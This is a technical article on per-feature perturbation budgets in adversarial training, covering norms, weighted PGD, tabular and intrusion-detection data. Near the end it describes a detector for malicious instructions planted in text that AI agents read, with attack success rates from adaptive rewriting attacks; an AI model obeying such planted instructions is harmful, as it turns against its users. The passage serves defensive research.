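# Per-feature perturbation budgets in adversarial training

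## Adversarial training and the size of a perturbation

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs. During training, an algorithm plays the role of the attacker by changing the training examples to make the model fail, and the model then learns from the changed examples. These changes must be limited, because an attacker who can change everything can turn any input into any other. Most work sets one limit, called the perturbation budget, for all parts of the input. A per-feature budget instead sets a separate limit for each feature, which is one of the numbers the model receives, such as the brightness of a pixel, an applicant's income, or the number of functions a program imports.

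An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies the use of such inputs as an evasion attack, and dates early instances to 1988 and demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to use gradients to find adversarial examples for neural networks.

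A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a picture by shifting the picture's input values up or down by 0.007. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is invisible to the eye. They explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products. If an attacker moves all d features by ε, each in the direction of its coefficient's sign, and the coefficients have average magnitude m, then the output moves by εmd, which grows with the number of features. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.1 and 10,000 features, each change moves the output by only 0.0007 on average, but together they move it by 7.

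### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss ℓ is a number that rises as the prediction f_θ(x) departs from the label y. Adversarial training puts in place of each example's loss the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ_i, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's loss on example i. The defender then minimizes the resulting loss over all n examples, which is the outer minimization. The inner maximum has no closed-form solution for a deep network, so training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

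Suppose the input has two features, the perturbation δ may have length at most 0.5, and each step has length 0.4. The attack starts from δ = (0, 0) and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, say (3, 4). Dividing by the gradient's length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the first step takes δ to (0.24, 0.32), whose length, 0.4, is within the budget. If the gradient still points the same way, the second step takes δ to (0.48, 0.64), whose length, 0.8, exceeds the budget. The projection then multiplies δ by 0.5/0.8, which gives (0.3, 0.4), on the edge of the allowed set. After some number of these rounds, the training algorithm updates θ on the input x + δ with the original label y.

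That last step assumes that the label y is also correct for x + δ. If it isn't, the model learns an error, and only the budget prevents this.

Searching for the worst-case perturbation matters more than simply altering the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits using the fast gradient sign method, a one-step forerunner of PGD that moves each feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In control experiments with random noise within the same limit, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. NIST considers adversarial training one of the most promising defenses against evasion, but notes that it lowers accuracy.

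### What each norm allows

We need a measure of size to say that a perturbation is "no larger than ε". The three common measures are all norms, which are rules that turn a list of changes into one number.

| Norm | Size of the perturbation | Largest change to one feature alone | Largest equal change to all d features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | ε | ε/d |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | ε | ε/√d |
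| L∞ (max norm) | largest absolute change | ε | ε |

For a given ε, an attacker who changes a single feature can move it equally far under the L1, L2 and max norms. The norms differ when the attacker changes many features. In a malware detector with 2,381 features and ε = 1, the max norm lets the attacker move every feature by 1 at once. An equal change to all of them can be only about 0.02 each under L2 and about 0.0004 under L1. An L1 limit therefore allows a large change to a few features or a tiny change to many, while a max-norm limit does not restrict how many features change. Some authors also use L0, which counts the changed features and ignores how far each one moves.

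### One limit for every pixel

The argument for a uniform budget came from images, where it was reasonable. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that because an 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. Every pixel has the same precision, so the same ε applies to all of them. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the more usual reason in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies. Pixels are continuous values within one fixed range, and small changes to them leave a picture that looks the same and shows the same thing.

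Even for images, the right budget depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for the handwritten digits, a quarter of the full range, because those pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. Norms also don't track human vision closely. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible yet produces a large distance. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while producing only a small distance. The uniform budget was therefore an approximation for images too, but a tolerable one because all the features were of the same kind.

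### Loan applications and program files

The features of a loan application measure different kinds of things. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) contrasts the pixels of an image, which all represent color, with a table in which one column holds a salary, another an age and a third a marital status. If the model takes these values in raw units, a budget of 1 lets an attacker add one dollar to the salary or one year to the age.

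Rescaling the columns first helps less than one might expect. The common method, standardization, gives each feature a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but it does not give them all the same range. If a yes/no feature is "yes" in 1% of records, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so after standardization its two values lie about 10 units apart. A budget of 1 then permits a tenth of a "yes", which no real record contains, but not a full switch between "yes" and "no", the only change that could occur. For a yes/no feature that splits the records evenly, the gap is 2. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack system for tabular data, criticizes plain L2 and max-norm limits for the same reason, that they ignore the mixture of binary features with continuous ones that cover large ranges.

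A small perturbation can also change a record's meaning, and with it the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", which is the smallest possible change under the L0 count. The applicant is now a worse risk and should be rejected, so a model trained on the altered record with the old label learns something false. Kireev and colleagues do not accept that this disqualifies an attack, because a fraudster who can afford a change and evade the detector with it is a threat whether or not the record still means the same thing. They also doubt that "imperceptible" has any meaning for a transaction that goes from $200 to $201, and ask why a defender should worry about that change and not one from $200 to $2,000. The two groups disagree about whether the budget should keep the label correct or describe what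 an attacker can do, and these purposes can call for different limits on the same feature.

Some features cannot change at all. An applicant cannot alter a date of birth, and *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) observes that Android malware that needs permission to read the phone's location must keep that permission to do its harm. Features are also correlated. In a German credit dataset used in the paper, loan amount and repayment length have a correlation of 0.62. A uniform L2 budget treats raising both the same as raising the amount and shortening the repayment, although the second combination fits the data much worse.

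There is some direct evidence that methods made for images work poorly on tabular data. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) concludes from its experiments that the fast gradient sign method works well enough on images but fails on tabular data. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), that method and PGD tended to make larger changes to features with a narrow spread than two other standard attacks did, as one would expect when the limit on perturbations ignores spread.

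### The weighted budget

Erdemir and colleagues replace the uniform budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that multiplies the perturbation before the norm measures it. In the simplest case Ω has entries only on its diagonal, one feature weight ω_i for each feature. If the attacker changes feature i and nothing else, the condition becomes ω_i|δ_i| ≤ ε, so the largest possible change is ε/ω_i. This is the feature radius. A larger weight means a smaller radius: with ε = 1, a feature of weight 10 can move by 0.1 and a feature of weight 0.5 can move by 2. With all weights equal to 1 the uniform budget returns. Entries off the diagonal tie features together, and these are what a budget needs if it is to charge more for the long loan with the short repayment. PGD needs a different projection for the new set, but the min-max objective stays as it was.

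Anyone who scales a table's features and then applies a uniform budget has chosen a weighted budget on the original features, perhaps without meaning to. Dividing each column by its standard deviation σ_i and then applying ‖δ‖ ≤ ε allows the same changes as leaving the columns alone and giving each feature the weight 1/σ_i. Dividing by the range instead, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do in their cost measure, gives another set of weights.

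Erdemir and colleagues illustrate the gain with a toy example in their *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021). Points of two classes lie in a plane, and adversarial training has to find a boundary that doesn't cross the region around any point. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the regions are circles, and the model separates them completely. But there is room for larger vertical changes, which the model could have withstood but isn't trained against. A budget of 0.8 uses that room, but the circles then overlap horizontally. For instance, the circles around two points of opposite class 1.2 apart are separate at radius 0.5 but overlap at 0.8. No classifier can satisfy both labels inside an overlap, and accuracy on unaltered points suffers. The remedy is a region with a radius of 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically.

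In the notation above, that is ε = 1 with weights 2 and 1.25. The shape of the region still depends on the norm. The authors call it an ellipsoid, which would require a weighted L2 budget, but the limits they give, |δ_x| ≤ 0.5 and |δ_y| ≤ 0.8, describe a rectangle, which corresponds to a weighted max norm. The rectangle lets the attacker use both radii in full at once, but the corner (0.5, 0.8) lies outside the ellipse because its weighted L2 size is about 1.41, well over the limit of 1.

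The toy example shows that unequal radii can beat any single radius, but it doesn't show how to find them for 2,381 features. The values 0.5 and 0.8 can be read off a plot because the example has only two dimensions.

### Budgets that vary by example

A separate line of work also objects to "uniform" perturbations, but uses the word to mean that every training image gets the same radius. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, argue that a small change to an image near the decision boundary yields a high loss, whereas an image far from it needs a larger change before the model learns much. They set the budget for image i to exp(α · margin_i) · 8/255, where margin_i is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class, and α is a positive constant that controls how strongly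 the margin affects the budget. An image exactly on the boundary keeps the customary 8/255, correctly classified images get more, and misclassified images get less. All pixels within an image still share one limit.

Kireev and colleagues set a separate budget for each example, based on the attacker's potential profit. If a successful fraud brings in g(x) and the fraudster wants a profit of at least τ, the fraudster will spend at most ε(x) = g(x) − τ on evasion. A $2,000 transaction therefore gets a larger budget than a $200 one.

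The two ideas can be combined as ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε(x). The matrix Ω sets the shape of the allowed region, and therefore how much each feature can change relative to the others, while ε(x) sets the size of the region around a particular example. Choosing Ω is harder, and researchers have argued for four ways of doing it.

One way to set the radii is to make them proportionate to how much each feature varies among real records. Another is to base them on what the attacker can change, with large radii for features that are easy to change, small radii for those that are hard to change, and zero for those that are impossible to change. Two other methods use how informative each feature is about the label, but in opposite ways. Erdemir and colleagues, in the versions of their method that use correlation or Shapley values (a measure of each feature's contribution to the model's output), give more informative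 features larger radii. LowProFool, the attack introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, multiplies each change by the feature's importance before measuring it, so more important features get smaller radii.

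## How a weighted budget changes the training attack

The feature weights from any of these four methods affect the trained model only through the perturbations that the training attack finds. Changing the weights changes the set of perturbations the attack may use, but whether the attack then uses different ones depends on how PGD takes its steps and how it returns to the set. The update rule printed in Erdemir and colleagues' paper uses the weights much less than their definition of the set allows.

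### A box or a shared budget

With the same weights, the max norm limits perturbations to a box and the L2 norm limits them to an ellipsoid, like the rectangle and the ellipse in the toy example. The box limits each feature separately, with |δ_i| ≤ ε/ω_i. In the ellipsoid the features share one budget, ω_1²δ_1² + … + ω_d²δ_d² ≤ ε², so an attacker who moves one feature by the full ε/ω_i cannot move the others.

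The box contains the ellipsoid and is far larger when there are many features. An attacker who moves all d features by their full radii reaches a weighted L2 size of ε√d. EMBER, the Windows malware dataset that Erdemir and colleagues used in their experiments, has 2,381 features, so this size is almost 49 times the L2 budget. A value of ε that suits one region is therefore little help in choosing ε for the other.

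All three applications in the paper (malware, credit and spam) use the L2 version. The paper describes its projection as one onto a ball of radius ε/ω_i for the i-th feature, which would be right for the box but not for the ellipsoid.

### The best attack in each region

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about gᵀδ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The best first-order attack is the allowed δ that makes this sum largest.

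In the box, an attacker can maximize each term on its own by moving the feature to its limit in the direction that raises the loss:

δ_i = (ε/ω_i) · sign(g_i)

The magnitude of g_i has no effect, so a feature with a tiny gradient moves by its full radius, just like a feature with a large one.

In the ellipsoid the features compete for the budget, and the simplest way to find the answer is to change variables. Let u = Ωδ, so that δ = Ω⁻¹u. The limit becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, which is an ordinary round ball. With Ω diagonal, the sum to maximize becomes (Ω⁻¹g)ᵀu. *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, a paper on combining norms, gives the standard solutions for unweighted regions (*Multiple Perturbation Attack*, 2022). For a round ball, the best vector points in the same direction as the one it is multiplied by and has length ε. Here that gives u = εΩ⁻¹g/‖Ω⁻¹g‖₂. Converting back to δ brings in a second Ω⁻¹:

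δ = εΩ⁻²g / ‖Ω⁻¹g‖₂

The loss rises by ε‖Ω⁻¹g‖₂. A lower weight increases a feature's perturbation in two ways, because the attack gives that feature more of the budget and each unit of budget moves it further. If two features have equal gradients, one with twice the radius of the other moves four times as far.

The same substitution works for a weighted L1 budget, where the best attack puts the entire budget on the feature with the largest |g_i|/ω_i. It also works when Ω has nonzero off-diagonal entries, if Ω is invertible. The best L2 attack is then δ = ε(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹g/‖(Ωᵀ)⁻¹g‖₂, and a gradient on one feature can also perturb another.

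Suppose three features have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the label. Erdemir and colleagues give more strongly correlated features larger radii by using the inverses 1/|ρ_i| as weights, where ρ_i is the correlation of feature i. They then divide the weights by the length of the weight vector. The inverses are 1.67, 3.33 and 10, and the vector's length is 10.67, so the weights are 0.156, 0.312 and 0.937. With ε = 1, the feature radii are 6.40, 3.20 and 1.07.

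If all three gradients equal 1, the exact L2 attack is (5.66, 1.42, 0.16). These movements are in the ratio 36 : 9 : 1, the squares of the 6 : 3 : 1 ratio between the radii. The first feature accounts for 78% of the squared budget and the third for about 2%.

### Shrinking the whole perturbation

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that practitioners typically choose each PGD step to raise the loss most under the same norm that defines the allowed set. The projection then moves δ to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. For the max norm, the step changes every feature by the same amount, in the direction of the sign of that feature's gradient, and the projection clips each feature's change at its limit.

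For an L2 ball, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses the normalized gradient step and the whole-vector shrinking of the earlier two-feature example. Erdemir and colleagues keep this step and change only the shrinking. With the L2 norm of their experiments, their two operations are

δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖₂

δ ← εδ/‖Ωδ‖₂, if ‖Ωδ‖₂ > ε

where α is the step size. The step takes no account of Ω. The second operation multiplies every feature by the same number, so it can't move δ away from a heavily weighted feature and toward a lightly weighted one. In the three-feature example, the steps from zero run along (1, 1, 1), and the result at the edge of the allowed set is (1, 1, 1). All three features move equally, although their radii differ by a factor of six.

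| Attack, with all gradients equal to 1 and ε = 1 | Perturbation | First-order rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted box, exact | (6.40, 3.20, 1.07) | 10.67 |
| Weighted L2, exact | (5.66, 1.42, 0.16) | 7.24 |
| Weighted L1, exact | (6.40, 0, 0) | 6.40 |
| Weighted L2, whole-vector shrinking | (1, 1, 1) | 3.00 |
| Uniform L2, exact | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 1.73 |

The shrunken perturbation is in the weighted set, but it achieves only 41% of the increase in loss that the set permits. In a proof for their certificates, Erdemir and colleagues derive the maximum of a linear function over the weighted set, which for L2 is the same ε‖Ω⁻¹g‖₂ as above. Their training attack, as printed, reaches that maximum only when all features with a nonzero gradient have the same weight.

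Shrinking the whole vector gives the nearest allowed point in a round ball, but not in an ellipsoid. If a step takes δ to (2, 2, 2), shrinking returns it to (1, 1, 1), a distance of 1.73. The nearest allowed point is about (1.93, 1.73, 0.84), only 1.19 away. Its coordinates are δ'_i = δ_i/(1 + λω_i²), where λ is found by searching for the value that puts δ' on the edge of the set. This projection reduces heavily weighted features the most. When the loss is linear, alternating plain gradient steps with this projection leads to the exact attack, though it may take many steps. The search for λ adds computation to each step, and according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), strong PGD attacks may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately.

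A correction that takes less computation is to keep the shrinking and change the step. In the variable u, the allowed set is a ball of radius ε, so shrinking u to length ε is the correct projection. Converted back to δ, this projection is the formula that Erdemir and colleagues print. The matching step is αΩ⁻²g/‖Ω⁻¹g‖₂, but their algorithm uses αg/‖g‖₂, which is the step for an unweighted ℓ₂ budget.

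### Equal lengths on a linear model

A further consequence for comparisons between methods follows from the printed equations, though it is not a finding of Erdemir and colleagues.

Take a linear model with score wᵀx + b and a loss that falls as the score for the correct class rises. Wherever the attack is, the gradient points along w or directly against it. Suppose PGD starts from zero with a constant step size, the simplest form that *Stop Walking in Circles!* describes. Every step then adds to δ along the same line, and every shrinking keeps δ on that line. If ŵ is the unit vector in the attack's direction, T steps give

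δ = c·ŵ, where c is the smaller of Tα and ε/‖Ωŵ‖₂

The weights affect only c, the length of the perturbation. If the steps are too few or too short to reach the edge of the set, the weights have no effect. A random start changes little, because shrinking the perturbation reduces its random part each time, while each step adds more of the gradient.

Erdemir and colleagues compare their methods at matched distortion, choosing ε for each so that the average ‖δ‖₂ is about equal. On a linear model, the weights changed only the length of δ, so this matching removes their effect. In the three-feature example, correlation weights with ε = 1 and a uniform budget with ε = 1.73 both give (1, 1, 1). The lengths under two sets of weights can differ for a time during training as ŵ changes. But if the lengths are equal at the end, both methods train on the same altered inputs and so have the same condition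 for a finished model.

An exact weighted attack would keep its own direction when scaled to the same L2 length, 1.73. It would be (1.68, 0.42, 0.05), almost all of it in the first feature, and would raise the loss by only 2.15, against 3 for the uniform attack. The uniform attack follows the gradient, and no perturbation of the same L2 length raises the loss more than one along the gradient. Any advantage of exact weighting at matched distortion must therefore come from how it distributes the perturbation across features.

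A neural network differs because its gradient can change direction as δ grows. Erdemir and colleagues use networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, so the networks are piecewise linear. With two classes, the derivation holds while the perturbation stays within one linear piece. Outside that piece, the weights can affect the direction indirectly, because the amount of shrinking determines where the attack computes its next gradient.

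The lengths also differ between inputs, because on a network each example has its own gradient direction ĝ and the printed rule allows it a perturbation of length up to ε/‖Ωĝ‖₂. With the three weights above and ε = 1, an example whose gradient lies along the first feature gets a length of 6.40, and one whose gradient lies along the third gets 1.07. The feature weights then act mainly as per-example budgets, somewhat like those of Fakorede and colleagues but based on the gradient's direction instead of the margin. Matching the average length does not remove these differences between examples.

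On the spam data, with an average ‖δ‖₂ of 0.3, Erdemir and colleagues report a defense success rate of 58.3% with a uniform budget and 65% with correlation weights. Changes in gradient direction and unequal lengths might explain the gap, as might an implementation that takes a different step from the one printed in the paper.

The README that Erdemir and colleagues published with their code does not show which step they ran. It covers only the malware experiments, so it gives no evidence about the credit and spam experiments. It says that the function `omega` computes Ω and that `pgd_l2` uses Ω as the coefficient of δ in the constraint. This fits the printed equations, where Ω appears only in the shrinking, but the README doesn't give the update. The derivation applies to the malware experiments only if `pgd_l2` follows the paper.

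Erdemir and colleagues also test a variant called Combo, in which the attack applies the weighted projection first and the uniform one second, so that the result always satisfies the uniform limit too. They report results between those of the uniform and weighted methods, and explain that the strict limit on ‖δ‖₂ reduces the effect of the weighted projection. Under the printed equations, both projections only shrink the perturbation, so applying one after the other imposes whichever limit gives the shorter vector.

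### Weights of unit length

Dividing the weights by the length of the weight vector looks like a harmless way to put different methods on one scale. But if the squares of the weights add up to 1, no weight can exceed 1, and no feature radius can be smaller than ε. Every perturbation that the uniform L2 budget allows is also allowed by the weighted one at the same ε, because

‖Ωδ‖₂² = Σ_i ω_i²δ_i² ≤ Σ_i δ_i² = ‖δ‖₂²

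With two or more features and nonzero weights, the weighted set is always larger than the unweighted one. In the three-feature example, it has about 22 times the volume. The set grows even when all features are equally important, because d equal weights are each 1/√d, which gives a round ball of radius ε√d. On EMBER's 2,381 features, equal weights would make the radius almost 49 times as large.

Comparing methods at the same ε would therefore mean comparing a small allowed set with a large one. Matched distortion avoids this, since multiplying both Ω and ε by the same number leaves the set unchanged. Another solution is to scale the weights so that their product is 1, which gives the weighted set the same volume as the uniform one. The three radii at ε = 1 would then be 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38.

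Near-zero scores cause more trouble. Suppose the third feature's correlation is 0.001 instead of 0.1. Its inverse is 1,000, which accounts for almost the entire length of the weight vector, so its weight after division by that length is nearly 1. Its radius stays close to ε, while the radii of the other two features grow to about 600ε and 300ε. One uninformative feature has increased the radii of the informative ones nearly a hundredfold. If a correlation is exactly zero, the inverse does not exist, and a column that never varies in the training data has no correlation coefficient at all. The printed formulas for correlation and Shapley weights set no minimum score, so an implementation needs to add one.

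### Freezing a feature

A feature that the attacker cannot change should have a radius of zero. Since the radius is ε/ω_i, this requires an infinite weight. A weight of zero lets the attacker change a feature by any amount, because the change adds nothing to ‖Ωδ‖.

Erdemir and colleagues define the mask for their malware experiment as an identity matrix with the diagonal entries set to zero for every feature the attacks cannot change. The changeable features are the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section information of a Windows program. If this matrix were used as Ω in the constraint, it would limit changes to those features and put no limit on the frozen ones. Erdemir and colleagues clearly intend the reverse, since they state that the training attack perturbs only the changeable features. The README also lists "Masked" among the kinds of Ω that the `omega` function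 computes, so whether the frozen features stayed fixed depends on what `pgd_l2` does with the matrix.

The difference shows in an example where all three features have equal gradients, the third is frozen, and the other two share a uniform budget of 1. If the mask appears only in the constraint, the printed update gives (0.71, 0.71, 0.71), so the frozen feature moves as far as the others. An exact attack under that constraint would have no maximum, because it could move the third feature without limit. If the mask multiplies the perturbation itself, the result is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the third feature stays fixed as it should.

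TensorFlow's *make adv reg config*, a documentation page for Google's machine-learning library, lists a feature mask among the settings for adversarial training. A mask value of 1.0 for every feature is the same as having no mask. The norm that scales the gradient is set separately from the mask, as are the minimum and maximum values that each feature may take after the perturbation.

### A weighted PGD

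The simplest implementation uses the inverse weights, s_i = 1/ω_i, because a frozen feature then has s_i = 0 instead of an infinite weight. For correlation or Shapley weighting, s_i is the absolute importance score, raised to a minimum value if it is too small. The algorithm below searches over u and multiplies each u_i by s_i to get δ. The symbol ⊙ stands for this feature-by-feature multiplication.

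```
Before training:
    for each feature i:
        if the attacker can change feature i:
            s_i = max(|score_i|, floor)
            (use the floor if score_i is undefined)
        else:
            s_i = 0
    divide every s_i by the geometric mean of the nonzero ones

For each training example (x, y):
    u = 0
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at x + s ⊙ u, with respect to the input
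        h = s ⊙ g
        if ‖h‖₂ = 0: stop
        u = u + α · h / ‖h‖₂
        if ‖u‖₂ > ε: u = ε · u / ‖u‖₂
    δ = s ⊙ u
    train the model on x + δ with label y
```

For a box, the step becomes u + α · sign(h), and clipping each u_i to [−ε, ε] replaces the shrinking. In both versions, Tα should be at least ε, or an attack that starts from zero can't reach the edge of the allowed set. A linear model can quickly test the L2 version. If s = (6.40, 3.20, 1.07) without division by the geometric mean, ε = 1, and the gradients are equal and positive, the function should return (5.66, 1.42, 0.16). If it returns (1, 1, 1), its step ignores the weights.

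The choice of floor limits how much the radii can differ. With a largest correlation of 0.6 and a floor of 0.05, no changeable feature gets more than 12 times the radius of another. A floor of 0.6 would make all the radii equal again.

Tabular data often also has limits on the final values, such as no negative counts. If the original values are valid, clipping x + δ to the valid range after the last step never moves a feature further from its original value, so the result still satisfies the weighted budget. However, it may no longer be the strongest attack within both limits. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points to a general-purpose optimization solver as a reliable alternative for difficult constrained problems of this kind.

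The units also affect how to interpret the radii. Erdemir and colleagues standardize their inputs before training, so a radius of ε/ω_i in standardized units is σ_iε/ω_i in the original units, where σ_i is the feature's standard deviation. With correlation weighting, the radius in dollars, years or bytes is therefore proportional to σ_i|ρ_i|, and so to the absolute value of the feature's covariance with the label. This means the spread of the data helps set the budget even when the weights come from correlation alone.

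## Budgets that follow the spread of the data

The simplest way to set the feature radii is to divide each feature by its standard deviation and then use one ε for all of them. This requires no labels, trained model or theory of which features matter. Switching a column from dollars to cents changes nothing, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Every feature that varies gets a nonzero radius, so the training attack can test how much the model relies on it.

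Suppose two yes/no features each have zero correlation with the label, but the label is 1 exactly when the two features differ. Correlation weighting would give both features the smallest radius, although together they determine the label. Standardization gives each a radius of ε standard deviations, like every other feature.

Detection is another reason to scale budgets to each feature's spread. According to *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, the same change has more impact on a feature with a narrow distribution than on one with a broad distribution. Its "sensitivity" measure divides each change by the feature's standard deviation σ_i and adds up the results, so it is an L1 norm with weights 1/σ_i.

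### Standard deviations as weights

Using a single ε on standardized features is the same as using a weighted budget on the raw features with weights 1/σ_i, so feature i has radius εσ_i. If loan amounts have a standard deviation of $3,000 and repayment lengths have a standard deviation of 12 months, ε = 0.5 allows a change of $1,500 in the loan amount or six months in the repayment length.

Erdemir and colleagues standardize their data, so even their "uniform" baseline has unequal radii in raw units. They therefore test whether correlations, importance scores or masks improve on a budget that already follows the spread of each feature.

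The standard deviation is a poor guide when a feature has extreme values. For example, 999 incomes spread evenly between $20,000 and $100,000 have a standard deviation of about $23,000. Adding one income of $10 million raises it to about $315,000, which makes the radius almost 14 times as large for everyone. Dividing by the range would be worse, since that record would increase the range 125-fold. If one takes logarithms first, the same record raises the standard deviation by only about 7%.

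### Log scales in network intrusion detection

Many features of network traffic range from near zero to millions. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set budgets for such data on a log scale and worked out what they mean in raw units. The main dataset was a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a common benchmark for intrusion detection. Each record uses 82 features, such as duration and number of packets, to describe a flow, which is an exchange of packets between two machines.

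Zaro replaced each value x with log(1 + |x|), kept the original sign, and standardized the result. A step of ε on this scale multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ_i), where σ_i is the standard deviation of the log-transformed feature i. Across the features the attacker could change, the median factor was 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. At the median factor for ε = 0.2, a count of 999 bytes could rise to 1,899 or fall to about 525.

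The factors vary widely around the medians. At ε = 0.5, the middle half of the features could change by factors of 2.4 to 13. Zaro considered budgets up to 0.2 plausible, because an attacker who controls the sending rate and packet sizes could roughly double a typical feature, and kept 0.5 as a stress test. But even at 0.2, a quarter of the features could change by a factor of 2.8 or more. A single ε allows every feature to change by the same number of standard deviations, whether or not an attacker could change it that much.

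Zaro compared two ensembles of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) with two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer), using five random seeds. Each detector's alarm threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. The attacks could change 42 of the 82 features and kept each change within a max-norm limit. After each perturbation, the procedure clipped values to the training range, rounded integer features, and put minimum, mean and maximum values back in order. The attacks included PGD, a search that queried the detector's score, and a search designed for decision trees.

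| Detector | Lowest detection rate, ε ≤ 0.2 | Lowest detection rate, ε = 0.5 | Detection of unseen attack families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The convolutional network looks robust at ε = 0.2 and nearly useless at ε = 0.5, so readers need the raw factors to judge which result matters. Random changes of the same size barely affected the network, which kept a 96.7% detection rate at ε = 0.5. The trees held up much better under attack, perhaps because many of their splits use features that the attacker could not change, though Zaro did not verify this.

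For the last column, Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of training, such as port scans or password guessing, and measured how often the detector caught that family. All four detectors did far worse on these attacks than on altered versions of known ones. The three detectors tested on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, showed a similar gap. Robustness to changes of up to a few tenths of a standard deviation in known attacks was therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector caught new ones.

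None of these detectors was adversarially trained. Zaro evaluated no defenses and left open whether adversarial training would narrow the gap. The study supports translating ε into raw units but provides no evidence that training with such a budget works.

### One radius for each block of features

A detector of malicious instructions does provide some evidence on training. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes the detector, which is meant to protect AI agents that read web pages, emails and other text where an attacker may have planted commands. The detector classifies each sentence from 2,048 numbers. The first 1,024 represent the sentence by itself. The other 1,024 are the representation of the user's request and the whole document, minus the representation of the same text without the sentence.

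These two blocks may have different scales, so each has its own radius, equal to 25% of the mean absolute value of its features. If the mean absolute values were 0.04 and 0.004, the radii would be 0.01 and 0.001. A common radius of 0.01 would let the attack change features in the second block by up to 2.5 times their typical size. The radii were calculated once, from 24,665 training sentences. During training, the attack starts at a random point in the box defined by the radii, takes one signed gradient step of 1.25 times each block's radius, and clips the result to the box.

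The mean absolute value measures distance from zero, which can differ from spread. For a normally distributed feature with mean zero, it is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the 25% radius would be about 0.2 standard deviations. For a feature that always lies between 9.9 and 10.1, the same rule would give a radius of about 2.5, more than ten times the width of that interval. The rule is safest when features are centered near zero. A single average for 1,024 features also ignores any differences in scale among them.

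Liu and colleagues tested the defense on two sets of agent tasks. Another language model rewrote the attacks over six rounds in response to failures. The researchers varied α, the weight of the adversarial examples in the training loss. On the AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate was 8.0% without adversarial training and 4.2% with α = 0.01. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, fell from 57.6% to 49.4%. On the harder AgentDyn tasks, the same α reduced attack success from 8.6% to 6.9% and ordinary task success from 36.7% to 24.7%.

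Training on real paraphrases of the malicious instructions gave slightly better results, with 3.8% attack success and 50.5% task success on AgentDojo at α = 0.01. The box did nearly as well, even though the altered numbers need not correspond to any possible sentence. The experiments varied α but kept the radii at 25%, so they show that this budget can be useful without showing that separate radii are better than a common one.

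### Loan amount and repayment length

Scaling each feature by itself ignores the relations between features. Zaro checked eight identities that every unaltered test flow satisfied, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Averaged over the identities, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke one that involved a changed feature, and the figure was at least 74% even at ε = 0.05. A budget with only diagonal weights can't prevent this, because the limit depends on the size of each change but not its sign. If it allows two features to rise together, it also allows one to rise while the other falls by as much as it would have risen.

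The Mahalanobis distance takes these relations into account. It uses the covariance matrix S, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The length of a perturbation becomes

√(δᵀS⁻¹δ) ≤ ε

This is a weighted L2 budget in which ΩᵀΩ = S⁻¹. If the features are uncorrelated, it reduces to the weights 1/σ_i.

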